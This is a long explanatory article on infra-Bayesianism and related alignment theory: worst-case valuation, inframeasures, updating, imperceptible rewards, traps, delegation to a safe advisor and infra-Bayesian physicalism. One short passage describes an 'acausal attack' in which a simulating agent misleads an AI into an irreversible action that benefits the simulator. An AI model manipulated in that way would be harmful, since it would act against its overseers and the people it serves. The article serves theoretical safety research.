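With an ordinary probability distribution, the value of two tickets together is always the sum of their separate values. A Bayesian who put the chance of heads at 0.5 would value each ticket at +0.1 and the pair at +0.2. Worst-case values need not add up, but they are *concave*, meaning that a mixture of two options is worth at least the corresponding average of their separate values. An agent that tossed its own fair coin to decide which ticket to buy would expect a profit of 0.1 whatever the chance of heads, compared with a worst-case value of −0.1 for choosing either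 ticket outright.

### Why an observation is not enough to update on

The value of the heads ticket depends on whether the agent also has the tails ticket. Similarly, the value of an action after one observation can depend on what the agent would have done after a different one. An agent that ignores this may abandon its best plan partway through, which decision theorists call dynamic inconsistency.

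Appel posts under the name Diffractor, and Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, illustrate the problem with a small game. Someone tosses a fair coin, and the agent sees the result and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent does not know which of two environments it is in, and has no probabilities for them:

- In COPY, it receives 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
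- In REVERSE HEADS, it receives 0.5 when the coin lands tails, whatever it says. When the coin lands heads, it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

An agent that does not randomise has four possible plans.

| Reply to heads | Reply to tails | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
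| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" every time. Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent updates by applying Bayes' rule to each environment separately. Both environments made heads equally likely, so neither changes. Saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to stick to its plan. If it says "heads", its overall policy is worth 0.25 instead of 0.5.

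The agent's calculation leaves out how much it stood to gain if the coin had landed tails. Under its plan, that possibility contributed 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY (a one-half chance of receiving 1) and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS (a one-half chance of receiving 0.5). The agent gets the right answer if it adds these amounts to half of what it can earn now. "Heads" is then worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, for a worst case of 0.25, and "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75, for a worst case of 0.5.

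This is the purpose of the extra constant in infra-Bayesianism. For each distribution in the set, the agent stores a pair (*m*, *b*). Here *m* is what remains of the distribution after the agent deletes every outcome that the observation rules out. It is a *measure*, which assigns amounts to outcomes as a probability distribution does, except that the amounts need not add up to 1. In the game they add up to 0.5. The constant *b* is the expected reward from the deleted outcomes, which is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS.

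The agent cannot separately rescale each *m* back to a total of 1. If one distribution made the observation twice as likely as another, its *m* has twice the total, and separate rescaling would erase that difference. A Bayesian keeps this information in the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses, but an incomplete model has no probabilities for its members.

The agent can rescale the whole set at once. Let *E* stand for the worst-case expectation, and let *g* be the reward the agent would have received in the outcomes that did not happen. Then the updated value of a reward function *f* is

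(*E*[*f* where the observation is true, *g* elsewhere] − *E*[0, *g*]) / (*E*[1, *g*] − *E*[0, *g*]),

where [0, *g*] and [1, *g*] mean a reward of 0 or 1 in the outcomes that are still possible and *g* in the rest. In the game, *E*[0, *g*] is 0.25 and *E*[1, *g*] is 0.75. "Heads" therefore gets an updated value of (0.25 − 0.25)/0.5, which is 0, and "tails" gets (0.5 − 0.25)/0.5, which is 0.5. Rescaling changes the numbers but keeps "tails" ahead.

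With a single probability distribution, *g* cancels out of the formula, leaving Bayes' rule, which is why a Bayesian can ignore what would have happened if the observation had been different. In this case the denominator is the probability of the observation. In general, it measures how much the agent can still improve the worst case. If it is zero, the agent can't improve the worst case at all and the update fails, just as Bayes' rule fails after an event with probability zero.

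### Definition 7

Appel had planned to write only a short account of Kosoy's earlier posts on incomplete models. By Appel and Kosoy's account, the details turned out not to work, Kosoy found a better mathematical object, and the project grew into five months of joint work. Kosoy supplied nearly all the ideas and theorems, while Appel filled in the proofs and wrote the articles.

Definition 7 introduces that object for a compact space of possible outcomes and continuous reward functions with values between 0 and 1. For a set *B* of pairs (*m*, *b*), the worst-case expectation of a reward function *f* is the greatest lower bound of *m*(*f*) + *b* over all the pairs, where *m*(*f*) is the total of *f* weighted by *m*. The definition allows *m* to assign negative amounts to some outcomes, as long as *b* is large enough to compensate. These negative amounts are a convenience for the proofs and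 never affect a decision.

A set of such pairs is an *inframeasure* if it meets six conditions:

1. It has at least one member.
2. It is closed, so it contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its members.
3. It is convex.
4. It is "upper complete": adding any permitted pair to a member gives another member.
5. Its minimal members, those that nobody could produce by adding a non-zero pair to another member, contain no negative amounts.
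6. Its worst-case expectation is uniformly continuous, so small changes to a reward function can only make small changes to its value.

An inframeasure is an *infradistribution* if it also meets a seventh condition, that a reward of 0 everywhere has a value of 0 and a reward of 1 everywhere has a value of 1. This corresponds to the rule that probabilities add up to 1.

The second, third and fourth conditions involve no loss of generality, because adding limits, averages or larger pairs to a set never changes any worst case. The definition requires sets to include them all because two different sets could otherwise lead to the same decision in every situation. Under this convention, any two different sets give different values to at least one reward function.

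For the coin with a 0.3 to 0.7 chance of heads, the minimal members are the ordinary probability distributions in that range, each with a *b* of 0. If a bet pays *h* on heads and *t* on tails, with both payments between 0 and 1, its worst-case value is

0.5(*h* + *t*) − 0.2|*h* − *t*|.

The first term is what a Bayesian would expect from a fair coin, and the second is a penalty for depending on which side comes up. A ticket on either side is worth 0.3 before subtracting its cost, and the two tickets together are worth 1 because the penalty disappears.

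This formula alone determines the original set of pairs. This is an instance of the article's most important theorem, a duality between infradistributions and certain rules for valuing rewards. Every infradistribution gives a valuation that is concave, never falls when a reward rises, is uniformly continuous, and assigns constant rewards of 0 and 1 the values 0 and 1. Conversely, every valuation with those properties comes from exactly one infradistribution. Ordinary probability distributions are the special case in which the value of a sum of rewards is the sum of their values.

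The duality makes it much easier to carry over the rest of probability theory. A researcher can write a standard concept in terms of expectations, replace the expectation with a concave one, and work out what the result means for sets. Appel does this for products, conditional distributions and mixtures of hypotheses. A further theorem shows that updating on one observation and then on another gives the same result as a single combined update. Another is a counterpart of Bayes' theorem, in which the agent updates each hypothesis separately and then multiplies its prior weight by how much is at stake under that hypothesis in the situation the agent observed.

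These are the "various theorems proved about it" that the announcement gave as the reason for calling the definition substantial. The first few, including the one about different sets disagreeing, are fairly elementary convex analysis, and older books probably contain more general versions. The duality and the results on updating are stronger evidence that Definition 7 picks out the right object, because they show that much of probability theory still holds after the change. A later article by Vanessa and Diffractor lists *Basic Inframeasure Theory* as a mandatory prerequisite, and the agenda's work on physicalism, logic and games all builds on it.

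### How much of this was new

*Imprecise probability* is an older field whose books Kosoy and Appel discovered late. Its researchers call a convex set of distributions a credal set, and the worst-case value of a ticket its lower expectation. One traditional reading of the lower expectation is the highest price someone is definitely willing to pay for the ticket. For the coin, that price is 0.3 for a ticket on heads. The field has its own society, which runs summer schools. *Imprecise probability foundations* (Quaeghebeur, 2026) outlines a course that covers probability intervals, credal sets and interval expectations in a single day.

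According to the *infra-Bayesianism* entry in nLab, an online mathematics reference, infradistributions generalise credal sets, which in turn generalise probability distributions. The additional generality comes from the pairs. A credal set is an infradistribution in which every minimal member has a total of 1 and a *b* of 0. A set can start in that form and lose it after one update, as in the coin game.

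The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already published the update rule in 1993, in a theory that represents beliefs as rankings of actions instead of sets of measures. The original part of infra-Bayesianism is therefore the combination of sets of pairs, their dual description as valuations, and the connection to agents that learn by acting in an unknown environment.

The data a machine learning system encounters in use often differ from its training data. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) also uses credal sets, in this case to represent that variation, and lays the foundations of a learning theory around them. The paper starts from statistical learning from training sets, whereas Kosoy starts from an agent whose actions affect what it sees next.

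### The mathematics an entrant needed

Following the proof of Theorem 1 requires measure-theoretic probability, including martingales and conditional probability on infinite spaces. It also requires enough topology and functional analysis (the study of infinite-dimensional spaces of functions) to use fixed-point and separation theorems. *Basic Inframeasure Theory* assumes topology and linear algebra but explains some functional analysis. Its duality theorem uses the Legendre–Fenchel transform, a standard tool of convex analysis. A mathematics student might learn all of this by the first or second year of graduate school, but many people who work on machine learning never do.

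After hearing remarks that the theory was "quite a formidable body of work to chew through", Diffractor, Parker and Garrod (2022) wrote *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* for people who wanted to learn to develop their own proofs. They posted it on 1 September 2022, about two weeks before ALTER announced the prize. Kosoy and Appel no longer recommend their 2020 articles to beginners, because the notation is obsolete and they did not write them as teaching material. They now recommend *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* by Brittany Gelb, which covers ordinary reinforcement learning before generalising it. Gelb's articles came out in 2025, more than a year after the contest closed.

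### Is the worst case too cautious?

An agent that prepares for the worst may pass up good opportunities. If the coin in the example has a 0.6 chance of landing heads, the heads ticket has an expected profit of 0.2, but an agent that knows only that the chance is between 0.3 and 0.7 will refuse it.

Kosoy and Appel reply that the worst case is a guaranteed minimum. They use the name Murphy for whatever picks the worst environment in the set, and point out that an agent with no such adversary will do better than that minimum. This answers the objection that the theory predicts bad outcomes. It does not fully answer the complaint about missed opportunities, because an agent that refuses the ticket makes exactly 0 whether or not it has an adversary.

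A better defence is that the agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis. It has a prior over hypotheses, and it averages their worst-case values the way a Bayesian averages expected values.

The slot machines show how much difference this makes. Suppose the right machine pays a dollar on 40 per cent of plays. The gambler gives a probability of one half to each of two hypotheses. Under the first, the left machine pays a dollar on 60 per cent of plays, and under the second, it may do anything. The gambler considers three policies for 10,000 rounds: always play left, always play right, or play left until its total payout is 50 dollars less than 40 cents for every round played, then switch to the right for good.

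| Policy | Value if left always pays 60 per cent | Worst case if left may do anything | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | $6,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Always right | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Left until $50 behind | $6,000 | about $3,950 | about $4,975 |

A gambler with only the second hypothesis would always play right and would earn 4,000 dollars even in an honest casino. With both hypotheses, the third policy is clearly the best. It uses the better machine while that machine stays good and loses little if it turns bad. In the earlier dishonest casino, which cut the left machine's rate from 60 per cent to 10 after 1,000 rounds, this policy would earn about 3,950 dollars, against 1,500 for always playing left.

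The agent's caution therefore depends on its hypotheses and how much weight it gives them. Vague hypotheses make it timid, while sharp ones let it exploit the regularities it finds. This moves the difficulty to the choice of prior, as in ordinary Bayesianism. It also leaves open how quickly the agent can learn which of its sharper hypotheses are true. Regret bounds address that question, and Kosoy and a co-author published some for infra-Bayesian agents in 2025.

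Other rules for choosing under this kind of uncertainty are less pessimistic. Minimax regret, for example, compares each option with the best one the agent could have chosen knowing the facts. By refusing the heads ticket, the agent could miss a profit of 0.3, whereas by buying it the agent could lose at most 0.1, so minimax regret favours buying. However, adding a third option can reverse how minimax regret ranks the first two, which is a well-known drawback. This never happens with the worst-case rule, because it values each option independently of the others.

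Kosoy and Appel also use Murphy as a technical device in problems where the environment contains a predictor. In Newcomb's problem, there is a closed box and an open box containing $1,000, and an agent may take either the closed box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the open one. Ordinary models of an environment specify how it responds to actions, so they can't represent a predictor that responds to the agent's policy in advance.

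Their solution, which they call the Nirvana trick, replaces the predictor with a set of ordinary environments, one for each possible prediction. In each environment, an agent whose action contradicts the prediction receives an enormous reward. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he always picks an environment in which the prediction comes true. An agent that takes only the closed box is then guaranteed a million dollars, and one that takes both is guaranteed only 1,000, so an agent following the worst-case rule takes only the closed box. If the reward for contradicting a prediction is infinite, the trick can represent a very wide range of such problems, but the mathematics becomes ugly. If the reward is only the highest ordinary reward, repeated for ever, the mathematics is cleaner and fits better with learning theory, but the trick can represent fewer problems.

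## Reinforcement learning with unseen rewards and irreversible mistakes

The slot-machine gambler could learn which machine was better because every play showed its payout. Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes that an agent, too, either receives its reward as a signal or can calculate it from what it has seen. The agent then learns by comparing the rewards that different actions bring.

People often care about things they never see. In one of Kosoy's examples, Alice lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She may never find out whether it worked. An AI that has to ask a person how well it is doing is in a similar position, because it can't ask at every step. ALTER's list of examples includes two theorems about such agents, both from Kosoy's essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019).

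### A lamp in a sealed box

Kosoy begins with a problem that has three hidden states. The states are like those of a lamp in a sealed box with a green and a red button on the outside. The agent earns 1 for each step the lamp is fully lit, 0 for each step it is dark, and 0.5 for each step it is at half brightness, where it starts. Under one hypothesis, green lights the lamp and red puts it out, and under the other the buttons are swapped. Nothing outside the box ever changes, so the agent learns nothing from pressing the buttons.

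If the two hypotheses are equally likely, every policy earns 0.5 per step on average. An agent that knew the wiring would earn 1 at every step after the first. Regret, the reward lost by not knowing the environment from the start, therefore grows by 0.5 per step indefinitely. No mistake is permanent, since the agent can press the other button at any time, but it never learns whether it should.

The agent cannot avoid the problem by treating its best estimate of the reward as the reward. This preserves the expected reward of every policy but changes the regret. Suppose each reward counts 1 per cent less for every step of delay. This is a *discount factor*, γ, of 0.99, and it makes a reward of 1 at every step worth 100 in total. The agent can expect a total of 50, and an agent that knew the wiring would get 99.5, so the regret is 49.5. But the estimated reward is always 0.5, whichever button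 either agent presses. Measured in estimated rewards, the informed agent also gets 50, so the regret disappears although the uninformed agent has learned nothing.

The lamp's brightness is unseen and, worse, no experiment could reveal it. Kosoy compares caring about it to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence has no observable effects. Alice's case is different, because somebody can measure whether people in Africa are alive and well.

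### Rewards that an experiment can measure

Kosoy's solution is to attach rewards to *instrumental states*. An instrumental state describes how the world would respond to the agent from now on, by giving the probability of each next observation after every possible sequence of actions and observations. If no experiment could tell two situations apart, they are the same instrumental state. The lit and dark lamps in the sealed box are therefore one state and must have the same reward.

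An *instrumental reward function* assigns a number to each instrumental state and meets two conditions. It is continuous, so two states that would behave alike for long enough have nearly the same reward. It is also affine, so the reward of a mixture of two states is the weighted average of their rewards. Without the second condition, the reward would again depend on something unobservable, because no experiment can distinguish a half-and-half mixture of two states from a coin toss between them.

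Kosoy's second definition is based on experiments. An experiment is a rule for choosing actions that eventually stops with probability 1 in every possible environment. When the experiment stops, the agent calculates a score from what it has seen. The reward of a state is the average score of an experiment that starts there.

Theorem 1 shows that the two definitions are equivalent when there are finitely many possible actions and observations. Any experiment with bounded scores gives a continuous, affine reward function. Conversely, any continuous, affine reward function with values between 0 and 1 equals the average score of some experiment with scores between −2 and 2.

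The converse is harder to prove. Because the reward is continuous, some function of how the world would respond over the next few steps approximates it, and looking further ahead improves the approximation. A finite experiment can measure the first approximation, and others can measure each successive correction. The agent picks one of these experiments at random, favoring larger corrections, and rescales the score so that its average equals the reward. Every experiment ends, though the agent may occasionally pick a very long one.

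The experiment estimates the reward of the state in which it began, and may ruin that state. Suppose the box has a hatch. Opening it takes one step and shows whether the lamp was lit, but puts the lamp out. The agent can press green, open the hatch once, and then press the correct button forever. It loses 0.5 on average on the green press and 1 while the hatch is open, so its total regret averages 1.5, however long it continues. In the sealed box, its regret over 1,000 steps would be about 500.

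These reward functions do not depend on any particular model of the world, because they refer only to what the agent could do and observe. They are difficult to write down because a designer will normally start with a goal stated in terms of one model, such as "keep the lamp lit", and must extend it to every other way the world might be. Kosoy considered choosing the simplest extension, meaning the one described by the shortest program, but left the question open.

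### What Theorem 2 guarantees

Theorem 2 bounds the regret of agents that have to run experiments to learn their reward. The environment is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent can see its current state but does not know what its actions do or how much reward each state gives.

Kosoy illustrates this with a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. The robot can see the room perfectly, including which balls are gold, but it doesn't know whether gold is heavier than silver. It has to weigh something before it can tell whether it has sorted the balls correctly.

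The theorem makes four main assumptions:

1. There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent has a prior over a closed set of hypotheses about how actions change the state.
2. The reward has values between 0 and 1 and depends only on the state the agent sees and on the instrumental state. For a fixed visible state, it is continuous and affine in the instrumental state.
3. From every visible state, the agent knows an experiment, also with scores between 0 and 1, that measures the reward. Its average length is never more than some number *t*, whatever the environment.
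4. There are no traps. More precisely, starting in the worst state instead of the best one costs an optimal agent at most a fixed total reward, *τ*, under every hypothesis.

Then, as γ approaches 1 and the agent cares about an ever longer future, there are policies whose average regret per step is at most about

*C* · ∛[(*τ* + *t*)(*D* + 1)(*D*′ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))],

where *C* is a universal constant. *D* and *D*′ measure the complexity of the set of reward functions that the agent considers possible. Roughly, *D* reflects how many functions it takes to approximate the whole set, and *D*′ how many states the agent must test before it can predict the rewards of the rest.

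The bound tends to zero, so the agent learns. Its policy is based on posterior sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, then updates and draws again. In Kosoy's version, the agent also runs a reward experiment between these episodes. More frequent experiments reduce its uncertainty sooner but take up more time.

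This trade-off slows learning. The bound contains a cube root, where the bound for an agent that can see its reward contains a square root. When the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), grows from a thousand steps to a million, the part of the bound that depends on γ falls from 0.19 to 0.024. With a square root, it would fall from 0.083 to 0.0037.

Kosoy points out that the formula gives only the leading term. A smaller term depends on how complicated the possible laws of motion are, and it could matter in practice because realistic models may have exponentially many states. She also left hidden states, such as the lamp's, for later work. The essay's contribution is the generality of the experiments. Krueger and colleagues had already studied agents that can see their reward immediately for a fixed penalty, but they reported empirical results without a regret bound.

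### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The fourth assumption excludes death. Kosoy imagines a robot bodyguard that can save its client only by blocking a bullet with its own body. This may be the right choice, but the reason is hard to express with an instrumental reward function. If the robot would observe only blankness after its destruction, whatever actions it took, then being destroyed is a single instrumental state, with the same reward whether or not the client survives. Destruction is also normally a *trap*, an irreversible transition after which the agent cannot recover the lost reward.

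Traps, or irreversible mistakes, were the last of the eight prize topics. A two-world example shows why they require a different theory. In world A, an agent whose first action is "left" earns a reward of 1 per step forever, and an agent whose first action is "right" earns 0 forever. In world B, the rewards are swapped. The agent considers the two worlds equally likely.

| First action | Total after *T* steps in A | Total after *T* steps in B | Average total | Average regret |
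|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | *T* | 0 | *T*/2 | *T*/2 |
| Right | 0 | *T* | *T*/2 | *T*/2 |
| Decide by a fair coin | *T*/2 | *T*/2 | *T*/2 | *T*/2 |

Every policy has an expected regret of *T*/2, so regret per step never falls. The example of the lamp in the sealed box had almost the same regret, but for a different reason. Here the agent sees its reward and knows after one step which world it is in, but by then it is too late to use that knowledge. More confident beliefs reduce the expected regret, but it still grows in proportion to *T*. If world A has a probability of 99 per cent, going left has an expected regret of *T*/100.

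An agent can still do well in some problems with traps. If it could spend one step reading a sign that showed which way to go, its total regret would be 1. Traps are a problem when the agent can learn about them only by risking falling into one.

Algorithms that explore well in other settings can be dangerous here. Suppose an untried action is a trap, but the agent assigns 1 per cent probability to a hypothesis that it is the best action, and only trying the action would change this probability. Posterior sampling draws that hypothesis about once every hundred episodes, so after 500 episodes the agent is over 99 per cent likely to have tried it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a related result for a much wider class of environments. Under an assumption about the true environment, any agent that is certain to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment will end up destroyed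 or incapacitated with probability 1. Requiring this usual guarantee may therefore make an agent unsafe.

Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that the agent is reset at regular intervals or that it can always get back to the good states. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025), which appeared two years after the contest closed, makes the second assumption by requiring that, for any two states, some policy has a positive chance of getting from one to the other.

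### Planning with a limited memory

An agent facing traps can still be Bayes-optimal, meaning that it earns the highest average reward under its prior. In the two-world example, either action is Bayes-optimal. In general, though, finding a Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

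A corridor of switches shows where the difficulty comes from. The agent walks past the switches in order and sets each one up or down. Each of its hypotheses names three correct settings, such as "switch 2 up, switch 5 down, switch 9 up". As soon as the agent makes any one of the three settings named by the true hypothesis, a door opens to a room where it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. If it passes the last switch without making any of them, it falls into a pit and receives no reward from then on.

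Until the door opens, the agent learns only that it has not opened, so its plan is a list of settings. The best list opens the door under a set of hypotheses with the greatest total probability. Deciding whether one list works for every hypothesis is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

The agent has to find a good plan before it starts because it cannot return from the pit. If the pit had a ladder back to the start, the problem would be easy. The agent could set every switch up on its first walk and every switch down on its second, and one of these settings would certainly open the door. The delay would hardly matter over a long life.

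ALTER suggested studying the complexity of the problem for *finite-state policies*, which have a fixed number of memory states. At each step, such a policy uses its current memory state and latest observation to choose an action and its next memory state. With two actions and two observations, there are 256 deterministic policies with two memory states and 10 billion with five. For any fixed number of memory states, actions and observations, a computer could in principle evaluate every deterministic policy under every hypothesis and keep the best.

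Limiting the agent's memory is not enough by itself to make planning feasible. In the corridor, an agent that can see which switch is in front of it needs no memory to carry out the best plan, but finding that plan is still NP-hard. The number of possible observations would have to stay small too. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, proved that finding the best randomised policy is NP-hard even when the policy must ignore its observations and the MDP is known. An entrant would therefore have had to find a restriction that made planning feasible and still allowed useful policies.

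Success would have solved only the computational half of the problem. Even a perfect planner has a regret of *T*/2 in the two-world example.

### Starting from behaviour known to be safe

The other direction ALTER suggested, "bootstrapping from a safe baseline policy", gives the agent information that its prior lacks. The agent starts from a policy that avoids traps, even if it earns little reward, and looks for improvements.

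*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) had already proved a similar regret bound without resets and without assuming there are no traps. The agent can occasionally delegate a decision to an external advisor. It otherwise uses posterior sampling, with an added procedure that decides when to delegate.

The advisor has to satisfy fairly strict conditions. In *More precise regret bound for DRL*, it must never take an action that reduces the best achievable long-run reward, and in every state it must have at least some minimum probability of taking an action that is optimal for an agent that cares enough about the future. These conditions apply only while the world is in an "uncorrupt" state, and the advisor's own actions must keep it there.

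Suppose an agent can jump off a cliff, wait (which earns 0) or work (which earns 1). The advisor never jumps, but it works only 1 per cent of the time. An agent that knows the advisor is safe can delegate until it first sees the advisor work, which takes 100 steps on average, and then work at every step. It loses about 99 points in total, never jumps, and eventually earns a hundred times as much per step as its advisor. In the two-world example, delegating the first action removes the regret entirely.

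Kosoy describes the agent as avoiding the traps that the advisor knows about, so this guarantee doesn't protect it from traps that the advisor has missed. The algorithm also needs its parameters set in advance for a particular discount factor. A prize entry could have weakened the conditions on the advisor or replaced the advisor with a baseline that is easier to obtain.

Kosoy had also described a way to combine delegation with instrumental rewards. The model would divide states into living ones, where rewards must be measurable by a safe experiment, and dead ones, where the agent's actions have no effect and rewards can be anything. The robot bodyguard could then sacrifice itself, relying on its advisor's judgement about what happens afterwards. For the same reason, if the advisor would shut the agent down, the agent would help. Kosoy thought a reasonable regret bound was plausible under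 assumptions like these but did not prove one. A proof would have extended Theorem 2 and fallen within the traps topic.

### The background these problems required

An entrant working on traps needed to know MDPs and their partially observable version, in which the state is hidden. The main tool for safe baselines was regret analysis, especially methods for bounding how much a posterior-sampling agent loses before its beliefs settle. The question about finite-state policies required complexity theory, including reductions like the one from satisfiability and results on how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best answer. Theorem 1 uses convex geometry and some topology.

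Much of this material is standard. *Announcement learning theory online course* advertises a six-week introduction to the mathematics behind the agenda. The course includes MDPs, bandits and sample complexity, and is meant for people with roughly the ability of a university mathematics student. Neither of the suggested directions on traps required infra-Bayesianism, so a reinforcement learning or complexity theorist could have started on this topic with far less preparation than most of the others needed.

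## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and the definition of intelligence

The fourth example result is Definition 1.1 of Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, together with the theorems about it. The definition is a rule for deciding which computer programs the physical world is running. Kosoy and Appel needed it to describe an agent that is itself part of the world. Two of the prize's topics, measuring intelligence and learning a person's values, start from a later definition in the same article.

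### Hypotheses that do not start from the observer

The agents in the previous sections stand outside their environment and exchange actions and observations with it. Kosoy and Appel call this the Cartesian framework. A Cartesian agent's hypotheses predict what the agent will observe, whereas the laws of physics describe particles and fields. To derive predictions about its observations from those laws, the agent needs a *bridge rule*, which specifies where it is in the universe and how the particles there determine, for example, the pixels of its camera.

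An agent that follows Occam's razor halves the prior probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit in its description, and Kosoy and Appel suspect that a bridge rule takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics. An ideal learner needs only about a kilobyte's worth of wrong predictions to learn a kilobyte-long rule, but Kosoy and Appel argue that practical algorithms may learn much more slowly. In one standard regret bound for bandit problems, the time needed grows with the square of the information to be learned, and in the password problem it grows exponentially.

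The bridge rule also distorts what the agent considers plausible. Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera. "Every pixel is black" is a short description of an observation, so a hypothesis in which the laws of nature change at that moment is only slightly longer than one in which they stay the same. The robot would therefore have to take seriously the possibility that covering its camera changes the laws of nature. If the hypothesis had to describe the same event in terms of particles, it would be so complicated that it would have almost no prior probability.

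A Cartesian agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it cannot treat the fact that evolution explains how it came to exist as evidence for the theory of evolution.

Kosoy and Appel worry about an "acausal attack", in which a powerful agent in a hypothetical universe might simulate the surroundings of a real AI. The AI could not tell from its observations whether it was in the simulation. The simulator could arrange for a very short bridge rule, and if that saved 500 bits, the AI would initially consider the simulation 2^500 times as probable as the real world. The simulator could then make the simulation depart from reality at a chosen moment, so that an AI planning for the simulation would take an irreversible action that benefits the simulator.

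### Which programs the world runs

Kosoy and Appel describe the agent by its source code instead of its location. They start with a list of programs. The list includes the agent's own program, which outputs the action the agent takes after each possible history. A *computational universe* assigns an output to every program on the list. Only one such assignment is correct, but an agent with limited computing power does not know which.

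A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the computational universe and the state of the physical world. For example, the display of a working calculator depends on what the multiplication program outputs. The belief is a convex set of distributions, as in the work on forecasting, so the agent doesn't have to assign probabilities to every output.

The *bridge transform* (Definition 1.1) adds a third item to this belief, the set α of all computational universes that the physical facts leave open. If every member of α gives 63 as the output of 7 × 9, the world is running that computation. As Marcus Ogren explains in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), if one member of α gave 16 and another gave 42, nothing in the physical world could depend on the answer. Nobody could have worked it out in their head, typed it into a functioning calculator or arranged 63 objects in a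 7-by-9 grid.

Write *y* for the computational universe and *x* for the physical state. A distribution over triples (*y*, α, *x*) belongs to the bridge transform of a hypothesis if it meets two conditions:

1. In every triple with positive probability, *y* is a member of α.
2. Take any rule that replaces each computational universe with a computational universe, possibly the same one. Apply it to every *y*, leave α and *x* alone, delete the triples whose new *y* is not in α, and then ignore α. Whatever rule was used, the result belongs to the original hypothesis.

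The deletions can bring the total probability below 1, so Kosoy and Appel work with measures whose total is at most 1. The second condition means, roughly, that if the agent imagines any change to the outputs of programs that agrees with the facts in α, its beliefs about physics still allow the result.

The smallest interesting universe has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and one physical bit. The agent has no probabilities for the output but knows that the physical bit is a copy of it. Suppose the output and the physical bit are both 0, and α is {0, 1}, meaning that the program is not running. The second condition tests this triple by changing the output to 1. The change is allowed because 1 is in α, and it gives a world where the output is 1 but the physical bit is still 0. The agent's hypothesis excludes that world, so α must be {0}, which means the program is running.

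If the physical bit is always 0, changing the program's output contradicts nothing, so the program may not be running. For cases in between, Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability that the program is not running is exactly 1 minus the total variation distance between the distributions of the physical state under the two outputs.

| The physical state | Highest probability that the program is not running |
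|---|---|
| One bit, a copy of the output | 0 |
| One bit, always 0 | 1 |
| One bit, which is 1 with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0 | 0.3 |
| One bit, which copies or reverses the output depending on a fair coin | 1 |
| The same bit, plus a second bit that records the coin | 0 |

In the third row, the bit behaves as if it copied the output 70 per cent of the time and otherwise took a random value independent of the program. In the fourth, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the program does, so it carries no information about the output. If the coin is also recorded, the two bits together determine the output, although neither alone gives any information about it.

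The construction requires that the agent not assign probabilities to a program's output. If the agent is already certain that a program outputs 0, changing the output to 1 always contradicts the agent's beliefs, so the program counts as running whatever the physical world is like. Kosoy told a reader that with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, more or less every program would always be running. For example, she wrote, the universe would always be running 2 + 2.

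This suggests that whether a program is running depends on what somebody knows, which would be awkward for a theory meant to remove the observer's privileged role. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge the problem and tentatively reply that an agent that has learned a fact is part of the physical world, so the world now contains a trace of that fact. They wanted theorems showing when different agents would agree about which programs run, but had none.

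They justify the definition mainly by its mathematical properties, as ALTER asked entrants to do for new definitions. If the agent ignores α after applying the transform, it recovers its original belief exactly. Applying the transform again, with α in place of the physical state, reveals nothing further. Adding a program whose output follows from the outputs of others makes no difference. If the agent narrows its beliefs or describes the physical world in finer detail, the new transform never contains a possibility that the old one excluded.

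Kosoy and Appel also check the theory against the Cartesian one it replaces. They translate a Cartesian hypothesis into a physicalist one and prove that every policy keeps its original value if the agent cares only about its own experience and nothing in its environment simulates it.

### Preferences the theory cannot express

A physicalist agent cares about which programs run and what they output. An agent that wants diamonds, for instance, cares about computations that simulate the physics in which somebody defined "diamond". The agent therefore wouldn't have to rewrite its goal when its physical theory changes, such as when it learns that matter consists of quantum fields.

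The article measures *losses* instead of rewards, so lower is better and the worst case is the highest expected loss. To evaluate a policy, the agent considers the possibilities in which its source code follows that policy on every real memory. A memory is real if the world has run the agent's code at every earlier stage of it. Kosoy and Appel exclude fake memories because nobody can learn from experience without trusting their memory.

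The trouble is that the bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't. The last two rows of the table show why. An agent that knows only about the first bit has no evidence that the program is running, but a closer look may reveal the second bit. If the agent had ruled the program out, a more detailed description of the same world would have contradicted it. The transform therefore always allows for additional, undetected programs.

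Because the agent plans for the worst case, it has to assume that every program it doesn't want to run is running, unless the hypothesis forces the program's output to be harmless. Its preferences then behave as if running more programs could never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the *monotonicity principle*.

Kosoy illustrated it with an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Suppose the agent finds the red room worse than not existing.

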